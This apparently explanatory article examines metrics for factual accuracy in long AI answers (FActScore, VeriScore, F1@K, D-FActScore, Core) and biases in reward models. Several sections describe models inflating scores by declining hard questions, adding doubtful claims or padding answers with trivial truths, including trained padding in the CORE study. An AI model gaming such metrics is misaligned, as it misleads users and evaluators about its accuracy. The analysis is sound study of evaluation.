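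Because FActScore leaves refusals out of the average, a model can raise its score substantially by declining to answer. Suppose a model writes five biographies of famous people with a precision of 80% and five of obscure people with a precision of 16%. Its FActScore is 48%. If it declines to write about the obscure people, its score rises to 80%, although it has no new information. Whether this is an improvement depends on what users want, but the score alone doesn't show whether a model has more information or declines more often.

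Very short answers can score well too, because a biography with only three safe claims has perfect precision. To discourage this, the FActScore software by default applies a length penalty to answers with fewer than ten claims, according to a copy of its instructions on ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. A model can still get full marks with ten easy claims. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the refusal rate and the average number of claims alongside the score.

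### The first results

The three systems in the original study date from 2022 and 2023. PerplexityAI could search the web, and the other two could not.

| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 0.5% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| Claims per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore, checked by people | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Estimate by a scorer based on Llama | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
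| Estimate by a scorer based on ChatGPT | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |

ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80% for the most prominent people to 16% for the most obscure. Min and colleagues chose equal numbers of people from five levels of prominence, so the overall score of 58.3% doesn't show how often ChatGPT was right in everyday use, where users may ask about famous people more often.

PerplexityAI uses search, but its score also fell by about half for obscure people. Min and colleagues examined 30 of its unsupported claims, and a third contradicted a Wikipedia sentence in a single word, name or number. PerplexityAI dated the fighter Glover Teixeira's American citizenship to 25 November 2023, when Wikipedia gave November 2020, and said the baseball player Eric Hacker had been Pitcher of the Year, when he had been Pitcher of the Week. Citations did not help identify such errors, because PerplexityAI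 attached one to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

### How closely automatic scores match people's

Min and colleagues write that their automatic estimates come within 2 percentage points of the human scores, but the table shows this is true only if we choose the better scorer for each system. The Llama-based scorer was very accurate for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but about 10 points too low for PerplexityAI, while the ChatGPT-based scorer was accurate only for PerplexityAI. Someone testing a new model wouldn't know which scorer to trust without paying people to check some of the answers.

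A scorer's average can be accurate even when some of its verdicts on individual claims are wrong, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out. The ChatGPT-based scorer was better at identifying unsupported claims, but most of its mistakes were accepting claims it should have rejected, which inflated its averages. Scorers can also make the same plausible but wrong guesses as the models they mark. Several versions accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh, a Canadian architect, is Nigerian, probably because of his name.

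A different scorer can change the result a lot. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt the method with freely available models and scored the same GPT-4 biographies that Min and colleagues had used. The score was 50.1%, compared with 73.1% from the ChatGPT-based scorer and 59.9% from the Llama-based one. The relative results were much more stable. Across ten models, the new scores correlated at over 0.99 with each of the older sets, and the only change in the ranking was that the Llama-based scorer put ChatGPT slightly ahead of GPT-4. So FActScore is quite good for comparing models under identical conditions, but a statement such as "73% of GPT-4's claims are true" means little without the name of the scorer.

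### SAFE, LongFact and VeriScore

Wikipedia biographies are a narrow test. In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for long answers on 38 topics, and SAFE, a scorer that checks claims with Google Search. After splitting an answer into claims, SAFE also rewrites each claim to make sense alone, for example by replacing "his" with a name, and then drops claims it rates as irrelevant to the question. Wei and colleagues also added a measure of detail, F1@K, to the score.

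*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) objected that both FActScore and SAFE try to check everything, including opinions, advice and trivia. SAFE had extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". It had also split one statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world.

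VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as descriptions of a single event or state, including the details needed to identify it. The extracting model reads each sentence together with its neighbours so that it can replace pronouns. The scorer then searches Google for each claim, and a language model judges the claim from the titles and short extracts of up to ten results.

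Three people compared lists of claims from SAFE and VeriScore and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements, or 93%. The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAFE, because Song and colleagues left out its relevance check to save time and money. That check might have removed some of the trivial claims, though they found it also removed claims worth checking.

Judging the claims was harder than extracting them. When people checked 320 claims against search results, they found that the results supported 55%, contradicted 3% and left 42% unsettled. One claim, that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era began in 1868, was unsettled because no result mentioned both the tigers and the period. VeriScore counts both contradicted and unsettled claims as unsupported, so its rate of unsupported claims is not a rate of fabrication. Still, on 50 claims that three people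 each judged, all three agreed 82% of the time.

The best automatic judge that Song and colleagues trained had an F1 score of 0.84 against the human verdicts, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. An F1 score is an average of two rates that is high only when both are high. The first is the share of the judge's "supported" verdicts that people agreed with, and the second is the share of people's "supported" verdicts that the judge also gave.

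### What later models score

GPT-4o came first among the 16 models that Song and colleagues tested in 2024. Its VeriScore, out of 100, was 86.7 on LongFact but 56.7 on biographies. The models' rankings also varied by question type, so biographies alone are a poor guide to a model's accuracy on other kinds of questions.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on six sets of questions that call for long answers. Their hallucination rates were on average 10 and 13 percentage points higher, respectively, than those of comparable non-reasoning models. Chen and colleagues suspect that developers had focused on maths and code when training the models to reason. Both models were about a year and a half old when the July 2026 version of the paper appeared, so the finding may not apply to current models.

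The low scores in *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) show how much factual precision depends on the evidence used to check claims. The six small or older models tested scored only 6% to 14% on biographies. GPT-4o-mini got 13.3%, although Zhao and colleagues had measured over 90% for the larger GPT-4o. A difference in ability can hardly explain such a gap. Jafari and colleagues counted a claim as supported only if the documents they had retrieved for that question backed it up, and far more claims lacked support than contradicted the documents.

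*Only Say What You Know* (2026) keeps the VeriScore procedure but uses GPT-5 as the judge. A better judge should make the scores more accurate, but they won't be directly comparable with those Song and colleagues reported in 2024.

### Combining precision with detail

Factual precision doesn't measure how much an answer contains. In automatic scoring of 500 biographies per model, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had almost the same precision, 73.1% and 71.6%, but GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT made 37. The number of supported claims in an answer, called its detail level, was therefore roughly 44 for GPT-4 and 26 for ChatGPT.

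F1@K combines precision with recall, which here measures whether an answer contains enough supported claims. The designer of the test picks a target number, K. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, set out the formulas:

precision P = S/T

recall R = S/K, or 1 if S is greater than K

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S is 0

As long as S is no greater than K, we can substitute S/T and S/K into the last line and simplify:

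F1@K = 2S/(T + K)

The Tveskog biography has 30 supported claims out of 40. With K = 64, its recall is 30/64, or about 0.47, and

F1@K = 60/(40 + 64) ≈ 0.58.

The score depends heavily on K. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the tested models' answers to each kind of question, which was 26 for biographies. With K at 26, the Tveskog biography has full recall, and its score rises from 0.58 to 0.86 without any change to the text. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims instead, which would normally be lower.

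Jafari and colleagues object to basing K on the tested models. They argue that the number of facts a good answer needs depends on the question, not on how much a particular group of models tends to write. Including enough long-winded models in the comparison could raise K and lower the other models' scores. They propose measuring recall differently, by listing the important facts in outside sources and checking how many the answer includes.

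Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer answers. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged 16 sentences per answer and scored 56.0, while a later version averaged about 9 and scored 43.5. The researchers attribute the lower score to the shorter answers. A reader who wanted a brief reply might well have preferred the shorter answers.

### How sure a model must be to add a detail

The formulas also determine when adding one more claim raises the expected score. Suppose the chatbot could also name Tveskog's employer and would be right with probability p. With that claim added, the biography would have 41 claims, of which 30 + p would be supported on average.

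Under precision, adding the claim pays if

(S + p)/(T + 1) > S/T, which simplifies to p > S/T.

The break-even confidence is 30/40, or 0.75. A new claim has to be more reliable than the biography's existing claims are on average.

Under F1@K, with S still below K, adding it pays if

2(S + p)/(T + 1 + K) > 2S/(T + K), which simplifies to p > S/(T + K).

The break-even confidence is now 30/104, or about 0.29. If the chatbot's confidence in the employer is 40%, naming the employer raises the expected F1@K, even though the detail is probably false.

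This will be the case for any answer with fewer than K supported claims. The break-even confidence S/(T + K) is exactly half of the current F1@K, which is below 1 until the answer reaches K supported claims, so the threshold is always below 50%. It depends on the rest of the answer:

| Supported claims | All claims | Break-even under precision | Break-even under F1@K, with K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
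| 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 60 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 70 | 90 | 0.78 | about 0.78 |

In the first row, every claim so far is correct, so adding any detail that is less than certain lowers expected precision, while adding one with a 15% chance of being right raises expected F1@K. In the last row, the answer has already passed K, so more detail no longer improves recall and the two thresholds are nearly the same.

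Adding doubtful claims can raise F1@K even as it lowers precision. Suppose the chatbot adds ten claims to the Tveskog biography, each with a 40% chance of being right, and four turn out to be true and six false. Precision drops from 0.75 to 0.68, but F1@K rises from 0.58 to 0.60.

The same formula gives a refusal a score of zero because it contains no supported claims. An entirely false biography also scores zero, so a model with no information about someone loses nothing by inventing details. Kalai and colleagues criticized right-or-wrong marking of short questions for the same reason. In their terms, a threshold of 0.29 corresponds to a penalty of only about 0.4 points for each wrong answer, while a threshold of 0.75 corresponds to a penalty of 3 points.

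These conclusions follow algebraically from the formulas, not from experiments. They show which additions would raise the score, but a model will learn to make those additions only if someone trains it on the score or selects it for scoring well. Some researchers have used such scores as training rewards, and the choice of formula matters much more in that setting.

### Why the splitting matters

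A scorer has to decide what counts as one claim, and the decision can be fairly arbitrary. FActScore's splitting instructions include a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins. "Michael Collins was born on October 31, 1930" stays a single claim, but his role on Apollo 11 becomes three: that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the pilot for the Apollo 11 mission, and that he was the pilot for that mission in 1969. If a model got the year of the mission wrong, two of the three claims would still be right. If it got only the day of his birth wrong, it would get no credit for the month and year.

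A vague statement can count as much as an exact one. In another example, the statement that an actor played small roles "throughout the 1990s" is also a single claim. If correct, it can earn one point, the same as an exact date, although the date is far more informative.

The original Tveskog biography gave her birthday as 12 March 1931, when she was really born on 4 November that year. Suppose this date is one of the ten unsupported claims. Here is how the score changes if the chatbot writes something else, or if the scorer splits the date into a year and a birthday:

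| Statement about her birth | How the scorer splits it | Supported claims | Precision | F1@K, with K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March 1931 (wrong day) | One claim | 30 of 40 | 0.750 | 0.577 |
| 12 March 1931 (wrong day) | Year and birthday | 31 of 41 | 0.756 | 0.590 |
| In the 1930s | One claim | 31 of 40 | 0.775 | 0.596 |
| 4 November 1931 (correct) | One claim | 31 of 40 | 0.775 | 0.596 |
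| 4 November 1931 (correct) | Year and birthday | 32 of 41 | 0.780 | 0.610 |

If a date always counts as one claim, replacing the decade with an exact date can never raise the expected score, because the number of claims stays the same and the exact date can't be more likely to be right than the decade that contains it. If the date is split into several claims, a model that gets the birthday right can earn an extra point. The difference is small for a single date, but a biography may contain dozens of such details.

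An error can also count more than once. One model wrote that Ylona Garcia had appeared in three television programmes, but Wikipedia supported only one appearance. Splitting this produced eight claims, including that each programme is a TV show. The checkers accepted four, rejected the two false appearances, and marked the descriptions of those two programmes as irrelevant. The published percentages imply that irrelevant claims stay in the total, so the model lost four of eight points for two false appearances.

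Splitting a sentence can also lose part of its meaning. Song and colleagues cite the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. Confirming the victory and the reputation separately would not confirm that the victory strengthened the reputation. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, propose checking simple sentences whole and examining the parts only when a sentence has a complicated structure. They report that this improved accuracy with all five groups of models they used as judges.

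### The share of false claims and the share of faulty answers

Average precision can be high even when most answers contain an error. Suppose a biography makes 40 claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.98^40, or about 45%, so about 55% of such biographies would contain at least one false claim.

Real errors aren't always independent, and average precision doesn't show how they are distributed across biographies. If 100 biographies contain 40 claims each, 98% precision means that 80 of the 4,000 claims are false. All 80 could be in two biographies, leaving 98 without errors, or there could be one in each of 80 biographies. The average is the same, but someone reading one of the biographies would be much more likely to encounter an error in the second case.

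For this reason, it is useful to have error rates for both claims and whole answers. OpenAI published both when it released GPT-5 in 2025, in the same chart that gave o3's error rates on ChatGPT traffic. It found that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect and that 4.8% of its answers had at least one major incorrect claim. For GPT-4o, the figures were 12.9% and 20.6%.

The two rates for gpt-5-thinking are close, probably mainly because the answer-level rate counts only major errors. Its answers had 7.2 correct claims on average, which implies about 7.5 claims in total. If errors were independent, about 29% of answers would contain at least one, but only 4.8% had a major error. If all the false claims had been major, those 4.8% of answers would have had about seven each, making almost everything in them wrong. More likely, many answers had a minor error, perhaps a slightly wrong date,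 that the answer-level rate left out.

The gap between the claim-level and answer-level error rates is wider in figures that the news site Aigazine attributes to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, 0.8% of claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of answers had a major error. For GPT-5 Thinking, the rates were 1.1% and 7.3%. That model's claim-level rate is much lower than in the earlier chart, but its answer-level rate is higher, which suggests that OpenAI changed the prompts or the grading between the two tests.

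In its August 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI counted answers with at least one factual error of any kind, no longer only those with major errors. A language model with web access graded the answers. One set of prompts represented fact-heavy conversations, another came from conversations in which users had reported errors, and a third covered difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than GPT-5.6 Sol, had error rates over 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on the medical, legal and financial prompts, and roughly 30% lower on the other two sets.

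A 60% cut in the error rate per claim would reduce the share of biographies with at least one false claim by less than 60%. If the chance of error for each claim in a 40-claim biography fell from 2% to 0.8%, that share would fall by half, from 55% to 27%.

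## What claim scores miss when a biography merges two people

A biography can have perfect factual precision and still be false. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from 2023, for a biography of Dick Hanley. The model wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has pages for two men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. Each claim in the biography is supported by at least one of these pages, so its FActScore is 100%. But a reader would think the biography described one real man, when it actually combines two.

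The model attached a real date of death to the wrong man, much as Claude credited Karpathy with a real paper by other people.

### Checking each person against one page

Chiang and Lee collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average. For each name, a search program gave the models five passages, often about different people, and the models wrote a biography from them. To score the results, Chiang and Lee changed FActScore into D-FActScore, which works like this:

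1. Split the biography into claims, as FActScore does.
2. Group the claims that a reader with no other information would take to be about the same person.
3. Find the Wikipedia page that best matches each group.
4. Check each claim only against its group's page, and divide the supported claims by all claims.

Suppose a biography seems to describe one person, but seven of its ten claims are true of one namesake and the other three are true of another. Its FActScore would be 100% and its D-FActScore 70%. A real biography of John Hemming, which mixed a historian of the Incas with two namesakes, scored 100% and 71%.

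People checked 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People the text seems to describe | People whose facts it uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The correction moved Llama from second place to last. Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which made its claims easy to support, while Tulu was better at keeping namesakes apart. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate account of each person. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the models in the same order, but its score for Llama was 8 points too high.

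These models are long out of date, and the names were deliberately ambiguous, so the figures don't measure how often merging happens in ordinary use. They also don't undermine the original FActScore results, because Min and colleagues chose people who each had a single Wikipedia page. Scorers that search the whole web, such as SAFE and VeriScore, are more vulnerable to this problem, because a search for a common name may return pages about several people, not sorted by person. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that their method would be harder to apply to such search results.

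### True events in a false order

A text about the right people can still mislead by changing the order of events. In an example from *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025), Mike is violent, and Amy later leaves him and goes out with John. Putting the outing first makes it seem to have provoked the violence.

The MontageLie test contains 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model retold the story one event at a time as if the new order were real. The researchers made four false versions of each story. The easiest to detect reversed the order of 80–90% of all event pairs, and the hardest reversed only 5–15%. People who checked 200 of the false stories agreed that nearly all kept the events intact and changed the meaning.

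FActScore's AUROC for telling true summaries from false ones was 0.50, no better than guessing. The false summaries are wrong only in their order, which FActScore discards when it splits them into claims. When the same model, GPT-4o-mini, judged each summary as a whole, the AUROC was 0.64, the highest of the existing methods.

Zheng and colleagues then built DoveScore, which checks the order as well as the claims:

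DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

Here E is the share of event claims that the source supports, D is the same share for claims about lasting facts (such as someone's profession), and α is the share of all claims that are about events. O is 1 if the events are in the right order and falls to 0 as more pairs of events are out of order. DoveScore's AUROC was 0.65, much better than FActScore's but hardly better than that of scoring the whole text at once, so it mostly recovered the performance lost by splitting the text into claims. All of these scorers used fairly small models from 2024 and 2025, and a current model might do much better at reading a whole story.

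### One serious error among many true claims

Factual precision has a different weakness when the claims are independent. The score is an average, so a serious error in a long answer may barely lower it. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o falsify or remove the most important fact in each of its answers to 6,733 questions. In an answer to a question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, it changed Apache to Sioux.

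For questions with a single right answer, falsifying that answer lowered the average FActScore only from 82.6% to 76.6%. We would expect a drop of about this size, because each response contained about 22 claims and each claim accounted for about 4.5 points. Removing the key fact had almost no effect on the score.

Wanner and colleagues had GPT-4o label each claim as vital, okay or less important, and calculated precision for the vital claims alone. Falsifying the key fact lowered this score from 72.8% to 48.7%. When they flagged every answer with an unsupported vital claim, they caught 90% of the falsified answers but also flagged 45% of the unaltered ones.

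The labels helped much less with open-ended requests such as biographies. Precision for vital claims fell only from 82.7% to 75.4%, because the model labelled about 11 of the 29 claims in each answer as vital. The researchers point out that a person's job, achievements and birthplace have no established order of importance.

### Padding an answer with easy truths

A model can also dilute its errors by adding claims that are almost certain to be true. The long biography of Ingrid Tveskog, the invented hydrologist, has 30 supported claims out of 40. If the chatbot adds 20 statements such as "she was a person" and "she lived in Norway", and the scorer counts them all, precision rises from 75% to 83%. F1@K with K = 64 rises even more, from 0.58 to 0.81, because it also depends on the number of supported claims.

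Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed that training models to pad their biographies can produce high scores. Mistral 7B's ordinary biographies had a FActScore of 54.0%. Training it to write trivial statements raised the score to 83.0%, and training it to repeat itself raised it to 78.0%. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, reached 82.2% by writing trivia.

Their filter, Core, chooses which claims to count before the scorer checks them. It starts with a list of statements that are true of nearly any subject, such as "this person exists". It then gives each claim c the weight

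w(c) = −log P(c | the trivial statements),

where P is the estimated probability that c is true given the list. A claim with a probability of 99% gets a weight of about 0.01, and one with a probability of 1% gets about 4.6. Core keeps the set of claims with the highest total weight, provided that no claim in the set implies another. This removes repetitions as well as trivia.

With Core, Mistral's ordinary biographies scored 49.6%, the trivial ones 36.2% and the repetitive ones 21.9%. GPT-2's trivia scored 0.7%. In another test, the researchers falsified about half of the supported claims in each biography and added padding. With enough padding, the falsified biographies got higher FActScores than the accurate originals, but they never did when Core was applied. The filter relies on other models to estimate probability and detect implication, and Jiang and colleagues warn that it won't prevent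 every way of inflating scores.

Core also changes how much a wrong detail lowers the score. Core would keep only the most detailed of FActScore's three overlapping claims about Michael Collins's role on Apollo 11, because it implies the other two. If the year were wrong, the sentence would then lose all of its credit instead of a third.

### What weight should an invented quotation carry?

In April 2026, Jafari and colleagues proposed weighting facts by importance, but only when measuring recall. A language model rates each fact that a good answer could include from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and, in the main version, add them together. Then

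weighted recall = importance of the facts the answer includes ÷ importance of all the listed facts.

If Tveskog's profession gets 5 on both scales and her birthday gets 2 on both, their importance values are 2 and 0.5, respectively. The penalty for leaving out her birthday is therefore a quarter of that for leaving out her profession.

Jafari and colleagues measured recall, which accounts for the omissions that precision ignores. With all facts weighted equally, the six models they tested included only 3% to 11% of the listed facts in their biographies. The researchers conclude that models are generally better at precision than at recall, but on LongFact three of the six had higher recall than precision.

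The weights don't penalize fabrication. An invented quotation matches no fact on the list, so it can't lower recall, and it counts as only one claim among many in the precision score. Suppose a Tveskog biography has 39 true claims and the made-up remark about rivers, which gives it a precision of 97.5%. If the quotation counted ten times as much as any other claim, the score would be 39/49, or 80%. It would have to count 39 times as much to lower the score to 50%, and even more in a biography with more true claims.

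Capping the score avoids this problem. *PsyInterviewee* (2026), a test in which models play patients in mental health interviews, scores clinical accuracy from 1 to 5. A single severe error limits the score to 2, however many accurate statements surround it. Someone still has to decide which errors are severe. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) grades errors from 0 to 4 by how far they would mislead a reader. A date that is off by one gets 0.5 if the difference doesn't matter, a wrong middle name gets 1, and a wrong year for a major event gets 2.

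Tveskog's birthday would probably rank low on that scale. The quotation is harder to rank, because it may not mislead anyone about her career but it attributes words to her that she never used. Importance to the question is therefore a poor measure of how serious a fabrication is. Rosenbaum's 26 bad quotations were a small fraction of the claims in his book, but they were serious enough that he paid for a page-by-page correction.

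Wanner and colleagues leave the weights open, but suggest that they should reflect users' preferences and may depend on the topic. In their tests and in those of Jafari and colleagues, a language model assigned the weights. It would be better if the people who rely on the answers set them, since a genealogist and a newspaper editor may have good reasons to disagree about how much a wrong birthday matters. Scorers could help by publishing separate counts of false dates, names and quotations for users to weight themselves.

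### What a claim loses outside its sentence

All of these scores depend on the list of claims, and a claim can change meaning when a scorer removes it from its sentence. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." Without the year and the exclusion, the claim that France has 64.5 million people is wrong or impossible to check. Conversely, evidence can support a fragment but not the full claim, so *The Warrant Gap* (2026) accepts evidence only if it supports the claim with all of its conditions.

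Splitting answers into claims is usually accurate in simpler respects. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated its source answer, though another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text.

In a rarer error that matters especially for fabricated specifics, the splitting model silently corrects a false detail using its own memory. If it changed Tveskog's birthday from 12 March to 4 November, the checker would approve a date that the biography never gave. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) found that this happened mainly when the instructions allowed corrections. With neutral instructions, 0.2–0.5% of claims contradicted the source text in this way. The researchers did not measure how much this changed the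 scores.

The number of claims also depends heavily on the method. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, compared several methods on the same six sets of texts. FActScore's instructions produced an average of 22.9 claims per text and VeriScore's produced 8.3. DyDecomp, which decides whether to split a text at all, produced 1.7. The difference matters a lot when a text counts as supported only if every claim in it is supported. If a checker approves each true claim 98% of the time, independently of the others, it will approve a true text 85% of the time with 8 claims and 63% with 23.

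### Three ways to keep the context

TriQua extracts a core statement from a claim, such as "France has a population of 64.5 million", and attaches qualifiers for the year and the exclusion. The checker gets the full claim and marks which parts are wrong. The core and each qualifier are worth one point each, so if only the year were wrong, the sentence would score two out of three, compared with zero under VeriScore.

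Partial credit is fairer to the true part of a sentence, but it also reduces the penalty for a fabricated year. Adding a year can then raise the expected score, as it can when FActScore splits a date into several claims.

ElementCheck, by Wang and colleagues, avoids splitting most sentences. It draws a graph of the people, places and things in a sentence, with a line between any two that the sentence connects. If the graph is in one piece and no two items are more than three steps apart, the checker judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise it judges each connection using the full sentence as context, rewrites any parts it couldn't settle as fuller claims and searches again. With GPT-4o-mini, it checked 17.5 units per answer, compared with 33.6 for VeriScore and 94 for SAFE.

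Magomere and colleagues trained a small Llama model to get better at splitting sentences into claims. They first had it imitate examples from a much larger model, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct formatting, clear and complete claims, and claims that led a separate checker to the right verdict. The trained model averaged 8.1 claims per text. Because the reward depended on one checker, the model may not work as well with others.

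All three papers compare their method with VeriScore:

| Method | What the test measured | New method | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriQua | Average gap from human scores of ChatGPT biographies (lower is better) | 8.2 points | 9.0 points |
| TriQua | F1 on short claims with evidence supplied | 85.9 | 83.6 |
| ElementCheck | Balanced accuracy, supported or not | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| ElementCheck | Balanced accuracy, supported, refuted or unsettled | 57.1% | 51.8% |
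| Trained splitter | Average F1 for supported and unsupported verdicts | 71.8 | 69.8 |

Most of TriQua's gains are small. Its biography test probably favours methods that count small units, because the human scores came from FActScore's fine splitting. On short claims, the same model did slightly better without splitting, with an F1 of 86.2, than with TriQua. The gap was wider for a smaller model, which scored 87.6 without splitting and 83.5 with TriQua, partly because TriQua rejects a whole claim when any part of it fails.

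ElementCheck's results in the table cover 2,468 sentences that all the compared methods judged. On those, it was no better than VeriScore at deciding whether a sentence was supported, but better at distinguishing false sentences from unsettled ones. Its graph may matter less than the design suggests. Balanced accuracy was 66.1% when Wang and colleagues used the graph to choose sentences for closer checking, and between 64.5% and 65.7% when they chose the same number in other ways, including at random.

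### Errors that lie between claims

Splitting the merged biography of Dick Hanley into claims more carefully would not have exposed the error. The claim "Dick Hanley died in 1970" is complete, date included, and a page about a man of that name supports it. Only a method that checks the whole biography against one person, as D-FActScore does, would detect the merger. D-FActScore would still accept a biography that put the events of one person's life in the wrong order, if that person's page supported each event.

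The remedies also differ in how heavily they penalize a wrong detail. Core would give the Collins sentence no credit if the year were wrong, while TriQua would give it partial credit. Choosing between them is a question of weighting, which more accurate splitting can't settle.

False explanations are even harder to catch. In an example from Chiang and Lee, Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the second doesn't explain the first. ElementCheck has a fair chance of catching this because it keeps the sentence whole, but a biography can spread a false explanation over two paragraphs. It might say that Tveskog lost a dispute over funding, and later that this drove her out of the university. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that checking sentences only partly covers such errors.

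## Whether ordinary training rewards specific answers over vague ones

In ordinary preference training, the reward model learns from people's preferences between whole answers, not from judgments of individual claims. DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that this process leads models to fabricate, because raters prefer confident, complete answers to admissions of ignorance and so teach models to sound informed whether or not they are.

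The argument is plausible, but DeVilling presents no new data and treats confidence, length and detail as much the same thing. An answer can be confident but vague ("She was certainly a leading figure in her field") or hesitant but specific ("possibly 12 March 1931"). Studies that separate these features find more mixed results.

### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested how reward models respond to five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature they took 100 questions and made pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature:

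1. GPT-4o answered the question.
2. It rewrote the answer to strengthen the feature, for example by making it longer and changing nothing else.
3. It rewrote the result in the opposite direction, for example by making it shorter.
4. Reward models scored the two rewritten versions, and people chose between them.

The third step controls for the unintended changes that rewriting makes to an answer. If both versions are rewrites, these changes should largely cancel out.

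Four open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs on average, while people preferred it in 33.7%. The reward models scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, and people preferred it in 20.9%, so the models penalized jargon slightly, but much less than people did. The reward models scored the vaguer version higher about 61% of the time, and people chose it far less often. Excluding ties, the human figures come from only about 90 pairs per feature, so the 33.7% has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points.

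The vagueness result fits poorly with DeVilling's account. If training rewarded detail itself, the reward models should have scored the more concrete version higher.

Some of these preferences may come from the training data. All four reward models were trained on the same collection of human choices, and Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from it. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Training may have amplified slight tendencies like this. The preferences were also fairly easy to change. After further training on pairs in which the long, vague or jargon-filled answer was marked as the worse one, the reward models scored the vaguer version higher only 38.5% of the time and the longer version higher 45.2% of the time. Their performance on a general test of reward models dropped only a little.

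### What "vague" meant in the experiment

The vague answers in this experiment were broad rather than cautious, so the results don't show that reward models favour cautious answers. To make an answer vaguer, the researchers told GPT-4o to write an overview that "sounds comprehensive" by touching on many aspects without giving much detail about any. To make it more concrete, they told it to go deeper into the most relevant aspect at about the same length. In their example on the benefits of exercise, the concrete answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague one lists weight, body composition, health and well-being.

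So the reward models were choosing between many broad claims and a few detailed ones. A coarser answer instead makes the same claim less precisely. "Born in the 1930s" makes no more claims than "born on 12 March 1931", and it doesn't sound more comprehensive. The reward models may have scored the vague answers highly for their breadth, in which case they might give a coarser answer no credit.

The researchers also did not check whether the added details were true, so some of the concrete answers may have contained fabricated specifics. They suggest that vague statements do well because they are hard to prove wrong, so raters penalise them less. That would also help a coarser answer, but they did not test it.

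There are other reasons for caution. The questions about vagueness were mostly about research on language processing, and the researchers judged those pairs themselves because the subject required expertise. In their published example, the vague answer is a series of labelled points and the concrete one is continuous prose. The reward models preferred list-like formatting in 89.5% of the pairs that tested it, so layout may explain part of the result. The reward models' training data also included OffsetBias, a set of examples designed to counteract known biases in automatic judges, including a preference for concrete detail. Reward models trained on other data might well favour detail more.

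### What people reward

The evidence for DeVilling's account is stronger when it comes to people. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowdworkers then looked for errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed some factual errors in all kinds of answers, but more in the assertive ones.

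The cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims. The researchers found fewer factual errors in them than in ordinary answers, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more. This is close to a case of people penalising accurate vagueness, though the instruction changed the tone as well as the content. A model that says less in a confident voice might not be penalised in the same way.

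Separate groups rated the overall quality of the answers, and the correlation between quality and assertiveness was 0.68. In another part of the study, declining a reasonable request lowered the quality rating more than any other fault, and much more than factual errors did. A reward model trained on such ratings would therefore penalize refusals more than factual errors.

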